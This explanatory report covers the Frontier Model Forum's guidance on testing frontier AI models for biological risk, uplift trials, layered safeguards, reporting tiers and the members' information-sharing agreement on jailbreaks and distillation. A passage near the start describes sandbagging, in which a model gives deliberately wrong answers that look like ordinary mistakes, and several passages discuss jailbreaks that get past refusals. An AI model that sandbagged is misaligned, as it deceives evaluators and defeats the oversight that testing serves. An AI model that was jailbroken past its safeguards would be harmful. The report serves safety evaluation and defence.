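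At this point the company can add safeguards as a precaution, or it can run a threat simulation. In a controlled trial, one group of novices gets the model and the internet, and another gets only the internet. Both attempt harmless laboratory procedures that resemble steps in making a weapon. If 12% of the first group and 10% of the second succeed, the measured uplift is 2 percentage points. The Forum acknowledged that there was no agreed method for turning measured uplift into an estimate of risk.

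Because trials are expensive, the Forum suggested running them periodically to measure the danger from AI in general, then applying the result to representative models. Developers don't always follow this order and may run several kinds of assessment at once.

### How a low score can mislead

In all three kinds of assessment, a low score is reassuring, so the worst error is a score lower than an attacker could get from the same model. Refusals can cause this error. If a model could answer 40% of the questions correctly but refuses a random half of them, and testers count refusals as wrong answers, it scores 20%. An attacker who gets around the refusals with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat them) or some cheap extra training can still get 40%. The Forum therefore described keeping "low-refusal" versions for testing as good practice, possibly with further training in the dangerous subject.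 Its earlier brief, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, calls this a maximal capability evaluation and advises testers to base it on a particular kind of attacker rather than one with unlimited resources.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Removing refusals would not necessarily help, because the model could give wrong answers that look like ordinary mistakes. Testers would then clear a dangerous model. In April 2025 the Forum wrote that some models could manipulate results in basic ways when told to, but that unprompted sandbagging did not yet appear to be a significant risk. Some developers had begun to cross-check answers and look for signs of sandbagging in models' reasoning. The Forum also thought an unexpectedly low score could justify more testing.

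Test results also depend on how many tokens (pieces of text) testers let the model use. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports results from a simulated cyberattack in which a model must complete a chain of steps by itself. Success rose with the number of tokens, with gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million and no sign of a plateau. At 100 million, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released in February 2026, never finished in ten attempts. Two months later, GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six. A score of zero therefore applies only to the token limit used in the test. The Forum's advice to leave a safety margin, or to treat results as expiring after a time, looks well founded.

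Bottleneck assessments have two further weaknesses. First, experts may pick the wrong bottleneck. For example, a model that cannot invent a new biological threat may still help someone make a known one. Second, testers usually examine one model at a time. The Forum gave the example of one model that is good at ideas and poor at implementation, and a second with the opposite strengths. Neither shows the dangerous capability when tested alone, but an attacker can combine the first model's ideas with the second's instructions. Neither developer would discover this by testing only its own model.

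### The Virology Capabilities Test

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from work the Forum helped fund. Its *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, published on 13 June 2025, announced support for three projects. Two were tests developed with money from the AI Safety Fund. The third was a large laboratory trial that the Forum funded with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics.

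The biosecurity organization SecureBio developed the first test, the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, with original photographs and microscope images. The second, from Nemesys Insights, has about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats and was still awaiting a review of whether publishing it would be dangerous.

The virology test is hard partly because of its scoring. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that the respondent has to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. Even four statements allow 16 combinations. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues, and they averaged 22.2%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar expert score of 21.1% for the 107 of the test's 279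 questions that require no images.

OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). By the Forum's standard, testers could therefore no longer use the bottleneck to rule out danger. But the result did not show that o3 was dangerous, because answering questions about experiments is different from helping a beginner complete one.

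The fund has since paid for more work of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, that shared more than $5 million in a second round of grants in December 2025. They include SecureBio, funded to test AI agents, and Morgan State University, funded to compare people's performance in cybersecurity with and without AI tools.

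### What saturation does to relative assessments

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. The April report names several benchmarks for relative assessments, including two general ones, MMLU and GPQA, that are now saturated. Leading models scored about 90% on MMLU in 2024 and passed 90% on the most widely used part of GPQA in late 2025. LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research, remained useful for longer. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the best model working alone scored 60.5% on it, though the study tested models from the first half of 2025.

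Saturation is most harmful when a developer wants to show that a new model is about as capable as an old one and can share its safeguards. If the old model scores 95% and the new one 96%, they look equal, even if the new one is far better at tasks harder than any on the test. Developers of the most advanced models depend on this comparison because they already treat earlier models as having crossed the common biology threshold, so they cannot use those models as examples of what is safe without safeguards.

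The Forum knew that models were saturating benchmarks and expected developers to replace those benchmarks with harder ones. Harder benchmarks help for a while, but METR observed that models seem to beat most new ones within months, and concluded that benchmarks alone are no longer enough to assess biological risk.

### Trials with novices

The laboratory trial that the Forum and Sentinel Bio funded had 153 participants, while earlier trials were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2025, with eight and ten participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the funded trial, which randomly assigned people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading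 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

Models made no significant difference to how many people completed all three core tasks, the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). On the easiest of the three tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the data afterwards and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

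The trial is good evidence against a very large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers had expected success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, since participants had an equipped laboratory and did not need to obtain materials. But 40% of those with models never uploaded an image to them, so more practiced users might have got more help. The Forum had a clear interest in the result and a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance and assessed samples without knowing which group they came from.

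The study by Zhang and colleagues, which tested tasks done at a computer, had very different results. It compared how 57 novices performed with and without models on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, it rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, which is above the expert average. The design was less rigorous than that of the laboratory trial. Ten participants without a science background alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order, and the researchers randomized only the 47 who did the programming and long-form tasks. Still, the difference on the virology test is large. Models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices used them poorly.

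*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the laboratory trial's transcripts and notebooks and found that the models' inability to replace practical skill only partly explains the trial's result. In one task, participants had to choose DNA fragments before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right ones, but many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 used the right fragments with the right method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was about 41%, rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count. Many of the other failures began with a wrong choice made at a computer. The models had often given bad advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

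Repeating the trial would also be slow. METR, one of whose researchers helped run it, says it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposed trials about twice a year to check whether the cheaper tests still predict anything, which is close to the Forum's own suggestion. That schedule suits models whose safeguards the developer can tighten later, but not models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot undo the release. Both studies also gave participants several companies' models at once, which captures the danger of combining them but makes it hard to attribute the result to any one model.

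### Who tests and who decides

According to the Forum, most developers keep the team that assesses a model separate from the team that builds it. Some add reviewers who challenge the methods and conclusions. Testers may also write down their methods and scoring before they start, so that they cannot adjust either to suit the result. The Forum was lukewarm about this practice because testers often discover the flaws in a test only when they run it.

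The Forum also described separating testers from the people who decide how to act on the results. It said the decision-makers should have the authority to stop a release or a training run, and should formally accept whatever risk remains. The separation protects testers from pressure to finish a project. But both groups may work for the developer, and the Forum expected the decision-makers to balance "competing organizational priorities", which presumably include commercial ones.

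Test results alone don't settle the decision. The Forum conceded that it had not given detailed guidance on when a capability becomes worrying enough to require stronger safeguards. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* includes results from a controlled trial in which Anthropic measured an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. Anthropic gave only Opus 4 the stricter protections, partly because of such trials. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that by April 2026, Anthropic's policy no longer specified in advance which test results would mean that a model had crossed a biological threshold. The policy instead called for "a compelling argument" about the risk. This allows better judgment when tests go out of date, but it makes the decision harder for outsiders to check.

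### Safeguards and how to check them

Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to reduce the risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the technical report of 30 June, groups the available safeguards into five classes:

- **Capability limitation:** keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, for example by filtering its training data.
- **Behavioral alignment:** training the model to refuse harmful requests and to behave acceptably when it acts on its own.
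- **Detection and intervention:** automatic monitoring of what goes into and comes out of the model, with a response when something looks dangerous.
- **Access control:** limits on who can use the model, which abilities they can use and what other systems it can reach.
- **Support for the wider ecosystem:** helping others to defend themselves, for instance by sharing information or supporting the screening of DNA orders.

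None of these is reliable alone. Filtering also removes knowledge that doctors and vaccine researchers need, and a model may still piece together what the developer left out. Methods that make a model "unlearn" something after training may be reversible with modest effort. Refusals also appear to be a weak barrier. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with access to models did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards, though this figure is based on participants' reports, and the researchers did not count how often safeguards failed. Developers therefore use several layers, in the hope that one will stop what another misses.

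The Forum recommended testing safeguards separately, to find weak components such as a filter that misses too many dangerous requests, and together, to find failures that arise only when the components interact. Developers can use their own staff, outside specialists who try to break the safeguards, or independent researchers, or they can reward anyone who finds a flaw. Many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect a real attacker to have, so that the results are conservative. They may also keep testing after release, because attackers find new methods.

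Estimating the risk that remains with safeguards in place is the least developed part of this work. Some developers and outside researchers had begun to combine data on how hard the safeguards are to defeat with expert estimates of who might try and how much effort they would make. Some developers also write out the whole argument for a model's safety, with its evidence and assumptions, as Anthropic did for Claude 4. The Forum set no pass mark for any of these checks, so each developer still decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough.

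## Who is told what: reporting tiers and the information-sharing agreement

After testing a model, a developer has to decide who may learn the results. Publishing them lets outsiders check the developer's claims, but a detailed account of how a model helps with biological weapons could help someone make one. In its brief of 18 March 2025, the Forum proposed what developers should publish about biological safety tests. The agreement it announced on 28 March lets members share more sensitive findings with each other.

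### Three tiers for biological test results

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) describes two dangers in publishing the results of these evaluations. An information hazard is the danger that a true finding helps someone do harm, and an attention hazard is the danger that a report gives someone the idea of doing harm, even if it contains no useful instructions. To limit both, the Forum sorted the contents of an evaluation report into three tiers.

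| Tier | Who receives the information | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Everyone | The research question, general methods, participants' expertise, models tested, sample tasks, main findings, full results on public benchmarks, limitations |
| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Complete threat scenarios, detailed methods and interpretation, techniques for raising the model's performance |
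| 3. Private | People responsible for dealing with the danger, such as the model's developer and sometimes government agencies | Ways to exploit a specific model, training data, private datasets |

As a precaution, a developer shares information more widely only if it is highly confident that doing so will not create either hazard. The tiers are only defaults. For eight of its 18 categories, including the main findings and the names of the models, the Forum marked the tier as dependent on the results.

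Suppose a company tests an unreleased model on its own set of 200 questions about virus experiments that have gone wrong. The model scores 70%, while virologists average 40% (the numbers are invented). During the test, staff also find a wording that makes the model answer questions it should refuse.

The company would publish both scores, the type of test, the virologists' training, the overall level of risk, the study's weaknesses and one sample question with the virus's name removed. It would tell trusted experts exactly what kind of attack it has in mind, where the model did best and what tools or extra training the testers gave the model. The 200 questions and the wording that defeats the refusals would go only to people who need them to act, such as the team responsible for the model or national security officials. The company would also keep any finding that points to the flaw out of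 the public report until it has fixed the flaw.

The company could share the wording more widely after fixing the flaw, or after a set time such as 12 months. The time limit fits poorly with the precautionary rule, because an old flaw may still be exploitable, but a deadline gives the company a reason to fix the flaw sooner.

The guidance is inconsistent about publicly available models with dangerous flaws. In one passage, the Forum advised naming a publicly available model, even if this increases the hazard, so that outside security experts can help. In another, it advised against naming a model with an exploitable flaw that could significantly increase biological risk.

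The Forum's experts also disagreed about whether developers should publish their techniques for raising a model's performance. Many wanted them published, but the Forum found too little consensus and put the techniques in the second tier. It suggested that a developer might still publish how many hours its testers spent or its general approach, which is the least readers need to judge a low score.

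Some experts wanted more openness across all categories when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders should be able to check the claim. But if a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepted that researchers might publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This is reasonable for any single model, but it means that the public learns least about the most dangerous ones. Anthropic and OpenAI already treat leading models as having crossed a threshold in biology, so the exception could now apply to many of the models people most want to know about.

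### A standard that asks for more

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which proposes a more demanding standard for public reports. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. A report earns a point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The total measures how well a company reported its tests, not how good the tests were.

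They complained that companies' reports often omit basic details of method. OpenAI, for example, had converted a published multiple-choice test into open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can follow such changes only if the company documents them.

To satisfy STREAM, the company with the virology test would have to publish considerably more. It would describe the type of attacker it has in mind and the capability that attacker would need from the model. It would state which score would have ruled out the danger and whether it chose that score before the test. It would also report which safeguards were active, how the testers drew out the model's best performance, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what the results meant.

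The Forum reserves much of this for trusted networks. Its approach is still fairly close to STREAM's, because STREAM asks for a summary of the threat rather than a complete scenario and lets companies black out the dangerous parts of a sample question. McCaslin and colleagues also cite the Forum's brief and share its concern about hazards.

STREAM's most useful addition is a check on what companies leave out. A company loses no points for withholding a sensitive detail if it shares the detail with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and that body provides a statement for the report. Under the Forum's tiers, readers have to trust that the withheld material supports the published conclusion. Since government agencies already belong to the second tier, the Forum could add such statements without publishing anything dangerous.

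### What the members signed

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all the member companies, six at the time, had signed by 28 March. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data.
- **Threats:** unauthorized access to a model or manipulation of it, including who might attempt this and the technical traces they leave.
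- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example with CBRN weapons, in cyberattacks or through a model acting autonomously.

The Forum had spent the previous year working with its members' technical experts and lawyers to define what companies could share and establish legal protections. It did not describe those protections, but competition law is an obvious reason for them, because it limits what rivals may tell each other. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, explains that in 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission advised that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to violate antitrust law, with an exception for information that could reveal business details or affect prices. On this reading, a jailbreak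 is probably safe to share, while records of how customers use a model are more doubtful.

The Forum had also tried briefings on material that members published. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. These trials showed that the Forum could reach the right people, but they were a weaker test of whether companies would share information they preferred to keep private.

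### Who would hear of a flaw

If a member discovers a prompt that gets its model to give detailed help with a dangerous virus, and suspects that the prompt works on other companies' models, it can share the prompt under the agreement. Security teams at the other five members can then try it and repair their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all tied to safety and security, such as improving safeguards or designing tests. A recipient may not use the information for ordinary product development.

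Mistral AI, xAI, governments, academics and the public would not hear of the prompt through this channel. The US government might learn of it another way. Meserole (2026) told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that many developers have their own voluntary channels with the government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The company that found the flaw may also tell nobody.

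The agreement allows wider sharing than the reporting tiers suggest. Ten days before the agreement, the Forum had put ways of exploiting a specific model in the private tier, but it included other developers only in the trusted tier. The two documents are compatible if a rival whose model has the same flaw counts as someone who needs the information to act.

### The case against the agreement, and the Forum's answer

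The text of the agreement is not public, so outsiders do not know whether a member can stay in if it only receives information, who settles disputes, or what happens to a company that uses a rival's information for commercial gain. Because sharing is voluntary, a member can withhold information even when it is important. It has a commercial reason to do so, since a report reveals its own weakness and saves competitors the work of finding theirs.

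The restriction to members is a separate problem. The Forum's founding mandate was to set up channels among companies, governments and other stakeholders, but the agreement provided one only among companies. An attacker whose jailbreak no longer works on the members' models can try it on the model of a company that never received the warning.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing depends on trust, and that companies will hold back information if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive position. It believes a narrow scope brings together the teams that build the safeguards and spares them information they cannot use. The Forum described limiting sharing to members as a first step. It also wrote that its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law.

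These are good reasons for keeping individual flaws secret. They are also fairly good reasons for making sharing voluntary, since a company that must report every flaw it finds has less reason to look for them. But they do not explain why the agreement itself should be secret. The Forum published the permitted uses in May 2026 without exposing any company's flaws, and it could publish the rules on disputes and misuse the same way.

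### What members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum first reported results from the agreement on 16 February 2026, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It said members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, other security flaws and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are biology or cybersecurity requests that can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It planned a pilot with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and wanted to distribute safety tools too sensitive to publish.

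Three months later, the Forum was still working to include other companies and exploring how to share information with governments. It wrote that the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but gave no example.

The Forum has published no figures on how much members use the agreement. Its page on the agreement, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists announcements from March 2025, February 2026 and May 2026. Neither these announcements nor the Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) gives the number of flaws shared, the number of companies that contributed or the time it took to fix anything. Outsiders therefore have only the Forum's word that the agreement works. A yearly count of the flaws shared would show whether members use it often or rarely, without revealing what the flaws are.

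### Using the agreement against distillation

The best-known use of the Forum's channel concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) covers people who covertly distill someone else's model, usually in breach of its terms of use. They may ask the model to reason through many difficult scientific problems, then train their own model on the answers. They may also have it grade other answers and explain its criteria. Ordinary users make similar requests, so the copying is hard to detect.

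The Forum treats this as a safety problem because the student model can acquire the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. This is a plausible use of the Forum, since companies that compare what they see can more easily recognize a copier who spreads requests across them.

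Safety and commercial interests are hardest to separate when the agreement is used against distillation. FDD points out that many leading Chinese models, allegedly trained on Western ones, are cheaper or free, so distillation also threatens the members' sales. The safety argument is sound, but a company would have reason to fight distillation even if it were harmless. The legal risk is also greater, because the companies might need to exchange large amounts of user data.

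FDD wanted new antitrust guidance and an amendment to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 that would explicitly cover AI companies. In his June testimony, Meserole said clearer guidance would be especially valuable on distillation. The government proposed its own exchange, led by the Department of Homeland Security, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Forum had submitted comments on the plan. In February 2026 a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency said there was no timeline for the exchange.

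The problem persisted in September, when Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct copying attempts may be fairly easy to stop, but that copiers can also buy conversations from third parties. Comparing records among members will probably help less with purchased conversations, because they may come from ordinary customers.

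### Why the Forum separates sharing from reporting

The brief of 12 May 2026 separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange through which companies and others learn about dangers in advance. Incident reporting means that a company notifies an authority after a specific event, usually because the law requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it.

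The Frontier Model Forum wanted narrow, precise definitions of the incidents that companies must report, written with input from the companies. It wanted near misses and early warning signs to go mostly through voluntary channels. It also warned against letting the sharing of information create a duty to report it, because companies would then share less.

The warning is reasonable, but this division leaves a gap. A serious flaw that nobody has yet exploited would often count as a near miss, so a government would hear of it only if the company chose to tell it. US aviation shows that voluntary sharing can include a public body without exposing those who take part. Pilots can send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details and does not punish anyone.

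Standards for incident reporting may also come from the new body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. OpenAI confirmed the joint effort on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The Forum has meanwhile begun to standardize how companies describe the flaws they find. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a method for rating jailbreaks that unlock cyber capabilities. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. On 10 November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compared the framework to CVSS, the scale security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. With a common scale, a company that receives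 several jailbreaks can fix the worst ones first. Five of the six members, all except Meta, supplied statements of support. Unlike the agreement, the framework is public, and the Forum is accepting comments from anyone until 21 December 2026.
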